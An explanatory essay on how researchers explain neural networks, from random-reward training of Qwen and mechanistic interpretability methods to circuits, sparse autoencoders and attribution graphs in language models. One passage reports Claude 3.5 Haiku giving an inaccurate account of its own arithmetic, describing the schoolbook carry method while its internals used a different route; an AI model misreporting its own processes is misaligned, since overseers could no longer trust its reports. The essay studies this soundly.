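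The smoothing account is better supported but incomplete. In 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that in very deep networks without skip connections (shortcuts that carry activations past some layers), batch normalization makes the gradients at the start of training grow exponentially with depth, so whether it helps depends on the rest of the architecture. Easier optimization alone also does not explain why batch normalization improved accuracy on new pictures in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Their Inception network fitted all the training pictures with or without it, but scored 85.75 per cent on new pictures with it and 82.00 per cent without.

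Engineers could use batch normalization for years even though the explanation of why it worked was doubtful. But the method works poorly with very small batches, and when engineers looked for substitutes, they needed a better explanation to know which of its effects to preserve.

### Random rewards

Explaining why a model does well on a task can be just as difficult. When a model's mathematics scores rise under DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, the obvious explanation is that the rewards for right answers taught it to reason better. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this by replacing those rewards with worthless ones. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, and tested it mainly on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

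| What the program rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the network's own most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Training Qwen with random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, though it should have produced none. When a coin flip decides the reward, a wrong answer is as likely as a right one to score above its group's average, so the updates favoring each should cancel out over many questions. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained the same way gained little or got worse, so part of the explanation had to lie in Qwen itself.

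Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. It did this in about 65 per cent of its answers before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards, even when the rewards were random. Its answers were also more often right when they included code. When the team told the model to use Python before this training, its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. On this account, training made the model use its best existing method more often rather than teaching it a new skill.

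That still left the question of how a coin flip could favour one habit over another. The team's answer was the clip ratio, which at its usual value stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a fifth:

1. Once a rare token passes its upper limit, positive rewards no longer push it up, but negative ones still push it down.
2. A token with a probability of 85 per cent has an upper limit of 102 per cent, which it can never reach, so it escapes this extra downward push.
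3. Over many updates, random rewards therefore favour tokens the network already prefers.

When the team removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

A rival explanation is that the network had already seen the test problems. Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of the text of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. It did this for none of the problems published after its release. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no network could have memorized. Correct rewards improved the network's performance on these problems, but random rewards did not.

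A third possibility is that much of the reported gain was not real. Nikhil Chandak and colleagues pointed out that several papers on reinforcement learning from early 2025, including this one, reported lower scores for the untrained networks than other researchers had measured. A network that loses marks for badly presented answers can gain many points by learning to present them properly.

These explanations are compatible. If random rewards strengthen whatever the network already tends to do, they could strengthen the use of code, the recall of memorized answers and the right answer format together. To test them separately, researchers would need an otherwise identical Qwen that had never seen the test questions, which outsiders cannot train without Alibaba's data. The closest substitute is the version of Olmo 3 that Ettinger and colleagues made for such experiments, which random rewards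 did not improve. This fits the memorization account, but Olmo differs from Qwen in many other ways. In December 2025 Peter Chen and colleagues reported that clipping under random rewards makes a network more confident in its preferred answers, but that this confidence alone does not raise scores. They also argued that random rewards can help networks that have not seen the test.

The rise in Qwen's score has several partial explanations, and nobody has established how much each contributes. The simple explanation is that the network improved because the program rewarded correct answers. This accounts for at most eight points on MATH-500, the margin by which correct rewards beat random ones. It better explains the results on the new arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards helped.

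### Cues that people cannot see

Sometimes researchers can identify what a network relies on and still find it hard to understand. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses pictures that engineers alter slightly to fool an image classifier. In the best-known case, a change invisible to people made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers assumed such mistakes came from overfitting to noise in the training pictures.

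Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence against this in 2019. They altered pictures so that a network misidentified the objects, labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on them. To a person, the labels looked wrong. The new network still did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about the objects. Networks trained on pictures without such cues were harder to fool but less accurate.

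These classifiers succeed partly because they use real patterns that people do not perceive. This explanation passes Woodward's test, because removing the patterns lowers accuracy. It does poorly on de Regt's, because someone looking at a picture cannot tell which class the hidden cues indicate without running a network. Buckner adds that useful cues may still be artifacts, like lens flares, and that researchers need a theory of which cues are artifacts.

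### One model, many tasks

Wilson offers an explanation for why the same kind of network can learn many different problems. Networks, especially large transformers, tend towards functions with short descriptions, and the regularities in real-world data also tend to have short descriptions. If both tendencies are real, they explain why engineers can use transformers for text, pictures and proteins without inventing a new architecture each time.

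A tendency towards short descriptions does not explain why one trained network, with one set of weights, can translate, write code and answer questions. It would help a hundred networks trained separately on a hundred tasks just as much. Wilson himself lists the relative universality of neural networks among the features that set them apart from other models. The explanation also does not predict which tasks a model will fail. Nobody could have used it to predict that Olmo 3.1 Think and Qwen 3 would score almost the same in mathematics and ten points apart in science.

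A more specific explanation is that the training text already contains examples of the tasks. Some web pages include a sentence followed by its translation, and a network trained to predict the next token can lower its loss on those pages by learning to translate. This explanation can be tested by removing the translations from the training text. If it is right, the network should then translate less well.

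In 2023, Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster of Google examined why PaLM, a language model not developed specifically for translation, can translate. They found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in its training data, covering at least 44 languages. They then trained smaller models with and without the text that mixed languages. Removing this text made translation substantially worse, but the effect shrank as the models grew. The translated pairs therefore explain much of the ability in small models and less of it in larger ones. Larger models must get more of the ability from another source, perhaps from what different languages have in common.

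Researchers could repeat this experiment for other abilities, though each would require retraining a model on altered data. The result would be a list of separate explanations, none of which would let anyone predict an ability not yet on the list.

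## What it takes to know a network's mechanism

Briakou, Cherry and Foster's experiments help explain why PaLM can translate, but not what the trained network does when it translates a French sentence into English. Explaining that means finding a mechanism inside the network, which the first condition of the four-part standard requires.

Philosophers worked out what a mechanism is mainly by studying biology. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines one as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors. The activities are the release of the molecules, their diffusion across the gap and their binding to the receptors. The organization matters because the cells have to be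 close enough for the molecules to get across. Unlike Hempel's account, this one needs no universal laws, which Machamer and colleagues think have few uses in molecular biology and neurobiology. They leave open how far their account applies to other sciences.

A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. If A leads to B and B leads to C, researchers should be able to name the activity behind each step. A description of a neural network's arithmetic already meets this requirement, but it is difficult to give a complete description in terms of parts whose roles people can state.

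Machamer and colleagues also distinguish descriptions of how something could work from descriptions of how it actually works. Suppose a program adds any two whole numbers below 100 without error. It could add column by column and carry, or look up the answer in a table of 10,000 sums. Both procedures give the same answers, so a perfect score is no evidence for one over the other.

### Four conditions for explaining a network

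Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these ideas to the field that looks for mechanisms inside trained networks. They count an explanation as valid in that field only if it meets four conditions. It must be model-level, explaining the network rather than the software around it. It must be ontic, referring to things that exist in the network rather than convenient fictions that merely help people predict it. It must be causal-mechanistic, following the process step by step from input to output. And it must be falsifiable, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines as yielding testable predictions.

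The model-level condition limits what the field can explain. No explanation that meets it could account for the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, because the network was the same both times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit and suggest that a separate field might develop to explain whole systems.

The ontic condition is harder to apply. The activations exist, but it is less obvious when a pattern of them stands for something, such as the letter "q". Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three requirements. The pattern must carry information about the letter, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to mislead the network by inserting the pattern where there is no "q". Researchers can check the last two only by interfering with the network.

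### Ablation, patching and causal scrubbing

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. Explanatory faithfulness is much harder to test. Suppose a researcher suspects that N, one of the 64 numbers in microgpt's feed-forward layer, detects a "q" and raises the probability of "u".

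The simplest test is ablation, in which the researcher sets N to zero and checks whether "u" becomes less probable after "q". If it does, the network needed N for this prediction. But some parts of a network are never zero in normal use, so setting them to zero may make the network fail just because the value is abnormal. Researchers therefore often substitute the part's average over many inputs, or its value on a different input. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how analysts' choices affect such results, cites a survey by Miller and colleagues that found the scores from these tests highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method. The study itself varies seven such choices together.

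In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the other. If N indicates that the latest letter is a "q", then copying its value from "enriq" into a run on "mar" should make "u" more likely after the "r". Lu and colleagues applied this method to the protein networks. Patching is more informative than ablation because the researcher has to predict which way the output will change.

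Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a test of whole explanations in 2022, which they called causal scrubbing. Applied to N, it works like this:

1. The researcher states what each part of the network contributes to the prediction. Here N carries only whether the latest letter is a "q", and the other numbers in the layer have no influence on "u".
2. The computer replaces N's value with its value from another name that has a "q" in the same role, such as "jacq" for "enriq". If the explanation is right, this makes no difference.
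3. It also replaces everything that the explanation calls irrelevant with values from names chosen at random.
4. The researcher measures how well the network still predicts "u". A drop in performance shows that the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Most ablations test only whether a part matters, while causal scrubbing also tests the claim that the remaining parts don't. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that an explanation can still pass for the wrong reasons, such as two of its errors cancelling out.

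### The Donkey Kong transistor

Such methods are hard to judge on a system that nobody understands, because there is no correct answer to compare the results with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was the processor of the Apple I and is virtually identical to the one in Atari's early game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections of all its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

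Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results like results from a brain might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which any program can use, and a game's code determines which ones it needs.

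The complete wiring diagram didn't help much either. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

Ablating part of a neural network doesn't by itself show what that part does. If removing a part N makes the network less likely to predict "u" after "q", N may detect the "q", or it may do something more general that this prediction depends on. An ablation that has no effect is also inconclusive, because another part may have taken over N's role. The risk of misinterpreting an ablation is greatest in a general system, which uses the same parts for many tasks.

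Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers who study neural networks can often do something close to this by choosing the network's inputs, and they can copy activations as well as remove them. The microprocessor study therefore gives strong reason not to name a part after the behaviour that fails without it, but weaker reason to doubt experiments on networks in general.

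### How a network adds modulo 113

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues published what is still the best-known explanation of a complete trained network. The network was a single-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights, trained to do addition modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to add the others almost perfectly.

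It works somewhat like a clock with 113 hours, on which 60 hours after 70 o'clock is 17 o'clock. The network in effect learned to use five dials. On each dial, moving from one number to the next is a turn of k × 360 ÷ 113 degrees, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, depending on the dial. For k = 14, the turn is 44.6 degrees, which puts 70 at A = 242.1 degrees and 60 at B = 156.1 degrees once whole turns are removed.

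The network's table of weights gives the cosine and sine of each angle. These are −0.468 and −0.884 for 70, and −0.914 and 0.405 for 60. The attention step and the feed-forward layer then combine them, approximately, by two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 lies on this dial. Finally the network scores every possible answer, at angle C, by how close it is to that position:

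cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C

The score for 17 is 0.786² + 0.619² = 1, the highest possible. But 25 is eight steps of 44.6 degrees further on, which is almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998. The other dials separate 17 from 25. The table weights all five dials equally, whereas the real network weights them somewhat differently.

| k | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
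| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. The numbers in its input table rise and fall at a handful of frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores. Removing the five frequencies ruined the network's performance, while removing the others did no harm.

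The explanation also made it possible to see progress during training that the test results alone could not show. The network memorized its training pairs early, then did badly on all other pairs for thousands of steps until its accuracy on them rose steeply. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. When Nanda and colleagues measured only the five frequencies, they found that the trigonometric method had been developing gradually long before the test results improved.

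### Clocks and pizzas

Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained many networks on modular addition and found that some of them used another method. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of multiplying cosines and sines. For 70 and 60 on the first dial, the average lies at 199.1 degrees, and doubling this angle and subtracting a full turn gives 38.2 degrees again. The average is also nearer to the centre of the dial than the two numbers are, at 73 per cent of the radius. Two numbers on directly opposite sides of the dial average to the centre, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other dials for them.

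Zhong and colleagues used that weakness to tell the methods apart, because a Pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several versions at once. Nanda's explanation may therefore be right about the network it describes but wrong about another that does the same task with nearly the same accuracy.

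Other simple tasks give similar results. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks that learned to say whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All of them always answered correctly. It then uses activation patching to find the smallest set of units in each network that controlled the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. That set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

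Bilal Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Dashiell Stander and colleagues in 2024 studied networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that the two groups' explanations of the same model both looked valid but contradicted each other. Wilson Wu, Jaburi and others then tried to turn the explanations into proofs of how accurate the networks are, but could not get a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation, which combined elements of both, guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and checking the proof took a third of the time needed to try every input.

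Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If they are right, the number of mechanisms depends on how much detail a description includes. Predicting which pairs of numbers will be difficult for a network still requires Zhong and colleagues' distinction.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit unrelated to ARC Prize, asks for more than a convincing description. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 weights.

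ARC's criterion is whether researchers can work out a network's accuracy from its weights. The ordinary way to measure accuracy is to try the network on random inputs. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, the typical error of such a measurement with 10,000 inputs is

√(0.953 × 0.047 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

and halving the error takes four times as many inputs. A mechanistic estimate, by contrast, reasons from the structure of the network. ARC wants it to be at least as accurate as random testing for the same amount of computation. If the estimate falls short, something that affects the network's success is missing from the explanation.

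The smallest of the three networks that ARC discusses has 10 weights and picks the smaller of two numbers. ARC also built an exact version by hand. Given 3 and then 5, this version first computes (3, −3) and sets the negative number to zero, which leaves (3, 0). When 5 arrives, it computes (5 − 3, 3 − 5), or (2, −2), and again sets the negative number to zero, which leaves (2, 0). The first position scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the second scores 0 − 2 = −2, so it correctly picks the first position, which holds the 3.

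The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly uneven. ARC showed that this unevenness causes errors only when the two numbers are almost equal, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas random testing would need tens of thousands of inputs.

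ARC has a second, stricter measure, which counts the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. It expresses them in bits, where one bit is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin toss. The analysis of the 10-weight network relied on 18 yes-or-no facts about the weights and on two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in 2,048 and so worth 11 bits:

18 + 2 × 11 = 40 bits

ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training put into the weights. It considers 40 bits a plausible match for that amount, since training probably had to produce the two near-equalities.

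The 32-weight network correctly finds the second-largest of three numbers 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of random testing by using approximate symmetries, but it is less sure that this network is fully understood.

ARC did not succeed with the network that has 432 weights and takes lists of ten numbers. It worked out what five of the 16 hidden units do. One of them, for example, stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one. This is useful because the second-largest number is the largest one left after removing the maximum. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But most of the remaining units have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to the parts of its own design. It has offered the problem to other researchers as a challenge.

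Nanda's network has about 500 times as many weights but was easier to explain, partly because modular addition is so regular and partly because Nanda and colleagues had less to prove. They identified the method and showed that the network depends on it, but did not have to calculate how often the network would be wrong. ARC's criterion may be too strict for many purposes, since an engineer could use the partial account of the 432-weight network to predict some of its mistakes. But the criterion makes it harder to mistake a plausible story for a full explanation. ARC adds that large language models easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should first be able to understand these networks.

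### When several explanations pass

The tests of faithfulness can also be too permissive. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logical operations can be combined in many ways to do this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first.

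The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, 536 ways of assigning logical operations to a circuit's units agreed with the activations. The researchers also started from two algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement each one. Using a form of activation patching as the test, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

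The total of more than 45,000 explanations somewhat overstates the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units. It is more troubling that two different algorithms both passed. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and the problem grew with network size. The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two units to five.

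Training one network on several logical operations at once instead reduced the number of explanations, for up to four operations. A general system, whose parts have to serve many tasks, might therefore leave less room for rival explanations, but a network with six hidden units is weak evidence for this.

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that people may not need to choose among the surviving explanations if each one lets them predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions for every experiment. However, explanations of a network that pass a given set of tests may predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run.

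Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and choose the level that suits what they want to know. This is a good answer to the worry that one method finds a few broad features in a network while another finds many narrow ones. It doesn't resolve the "exclusive or" case, because Méloux and colleagues kept both the level of description and the purpose fixed in that case.

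Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue the opposite, that every network has a unique explanation, namely its own internal computations. Uniqueness in that sense is easy to establish, since the network performs only one sequence of calculations on each input. People need a much shorter explanation, and there can be several ways to shorten the full one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation for a person depends on what that person already knows and wants to do. They recommend choosing rival explanations that are simple, still fit new data and are hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence.

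Better tests can also eliminate some rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does keeping only B or keeping both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct explanation, which includes both units, and leaves a tie between the other two. But if the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the B-only explanation predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both units.

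Méloux and colleagues left open whether language models have the same problem, and later studies suggest that they do. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a task has several faithful circuits with little overlap. Such circuits may be harmless variants of one another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found them interchangeable in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but *Explanation Multiplicity* found that the circuits it tested were not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so a researcher who tests only easy questions will probably underestimate how many there are.

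## How much of a large language model's mechanism is known

The largest network in ARC's AlgZoo collection has 1,408 weights. GPT-2 small, the smallest in a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million. Researchers have traced a few behaviours through GPT-2 small and much larger models, but how much of each behaviour they can explain varies a good deal.

### The indirect object circuit

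Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small rates "Mary" as more probable than "John". It ranks the two names correctly in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head is a separate attention step with its own queries, keys and values, and all the heads in a layer run side by side. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads, which mainly do three things:

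1. Heads at the second "John" match it to the first one and pass on the first one's position.
2. Heads at the end of the sentence pick up that position and change the queries of later heads, so that these draw less on "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, copy a name from the sentence into the prediction. With "John" suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary".

The team found the heads by working backwards from the prediction. It replaced one head's contribution along one route through the network with its value from a sentence about three unrelated people, and looked for the heads where this changed the result most. To test the finished circuit, it set all the other heads to their average output on such sentences and measured the gap between the scores of the two names. The gap was 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that:

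1 − 0.46 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 0.87

The circuit accounts for 87 per cent of the gap, but only if the feed-forward layers run as usual. Wang and colleagues did not explain those layers, although the model could not do the task with all but the first disabled.

A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then checks whether the two still agree. The two agreed when the team removed heads at random or removed all the heads of one type. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original gap. Part of the difficulty is that the model has backup heads. When the team disabled all three name movers, these took over the copying, and the gap shrank by only 5 per cent.

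The explanation did yield a correct prediction. If the model finds the right name by suppressing the repeated one, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

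*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent for GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence. The two figures probably measure different things, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank some other word above both. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains the choice between two names, which is only part of predicting the next word.

### Networks trained to be sparse

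Superposition is one suspected reason why such circuits are so untidy. The hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by training networks at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

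The networks learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used an algorithm to search for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average value. These sets of parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense network with the same loss.

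The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the text, the head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head computes an average over all the tokens so far:

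bracket signal = open brackets ÷ tokens so far

A second head triggers the double bracket if the signal is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.06. After 20 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has a signal of 0.10, and a simple list with one has a signal of 0.05. After 40 tokens, the nested list's signal has fallen to 0.05, so the network should wrongly close only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that it does fail on long lists, and that dense networks of similar ability fail in the same way. This is better evidence than Wang and colleagues' trick with the names, because few people would have guessed that the length of a list matters.

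Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even these connect to the rest of the network. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to it, and the circuit uses very few of them. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of equal ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the strongest models.

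OpenAI also tried to connect its sparse networks to dense ones by training a sparse network together with "bridges" that convert its activations into those of an existing dense network and back. When the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and carried the change across, the dense network became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, so most of what researchers have learned from the sparse circuits is about small networks that OpenAI trained to be readable.

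### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts in an existing model. An autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks the model's activations into parts and reconstructs them from those parts. It has to deal with superposition, where a model represents concepts using fewer numbers than there are concepts. For example, a model could use two numbers to represent three concepts, A, B and C, by assigning them directions like three evenly spaced spokes of a wheel: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

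1. Researchers record the model's activations at one point in the network on a large amount of text. One of them might be (−1, 1.73).
2. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. It sets negative values to zero, which leaves B with a strength of 2.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up. Here it gets 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−1, 1.74), almost exactly the original.
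4. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so training adjusts them to make this sum small: squared reconstruction error + penalty × total strength of all features. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time.
5. A person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and gives it a name.

The method relies on few concepts being present at once. If A and B both have a strength of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes a strength of only 0.5 for each, so the reconstruction is half the right size. Real activations have thousands of numbers and autoencoders have up to millions of features, so each overlap between features is smaller but there are far more of them.

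In May 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show which parts of the network normally use the feature.

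### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

To find out how features act on one another, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025. Each graph is a diagram of how a model arrives at one output for one prompt:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses sparse features to imitate what the feed-forward layers do.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, record how strongly each token draws on the earlier ones, and hold these attention patterns fixed.
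3. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as an error term, so that the substitute gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
4. With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A program computes these influences and removes the small ones.
5. The researchers name the features and group similar ones by hand. They then suppress a group in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph implies.

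Anthropic's graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 shows two parallel routes. On one route, features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 produce a rough estimate of the total. On the other, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a last digit of 5. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

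When the researchers asked the model how it had got this result, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. They think the model learned to describe arithmetic from text written by people, but had to find its own way of doing it during training. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares this mismatch to well-documented cases of people misreporting their own mental processes. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of its mechanism.

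Anthropic's account of how language models add may not be the only good one. In February 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three open-weight models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock, a trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues had found in a much smaller network. The models may add differently, or the two research methods may reveal different aspects of the same calculation.

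Holding attention fixed also removes part of what researchers want to explain. Gao and colleagues note that attribution graphs do not fully explain why attention heads draw on particular tokens. In the sentence about Mary and John, selecting which name to copy is most of the known mechanism, so a graph could show that the model copied "Mary" without showing why it didn't copy "John". Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and its published examples come from those successes.

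### Words that a model could say

In July 2026 a team at Anthropic described a cheaper way to read a model's activations. The model's last table of weights, which produces the token scores, is less useful for reading earlier layers, because they represent information differently. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a slight change in an earlier layer affects the last one, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. The result is a table of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. Leaving out a rescaling step,

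token scores = final table × average Jacobian × activation

The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activation tends to make the model produce at some point. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the method finds "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

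On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model computes the animal first. This makes it less likely that the swap works only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

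The team also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. It estimated the representation of an intermediate concept without the new method, by averaging the model's activations over prompts that imply the concept. It then split this estimate into a part that a few token directions can reproduce and a remainder. The first part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The table shows how often each swap produced the predicted answer over 90 questions.

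| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 60% |
| The part that token directions can reproduce | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's token directions held fixed | 6% |

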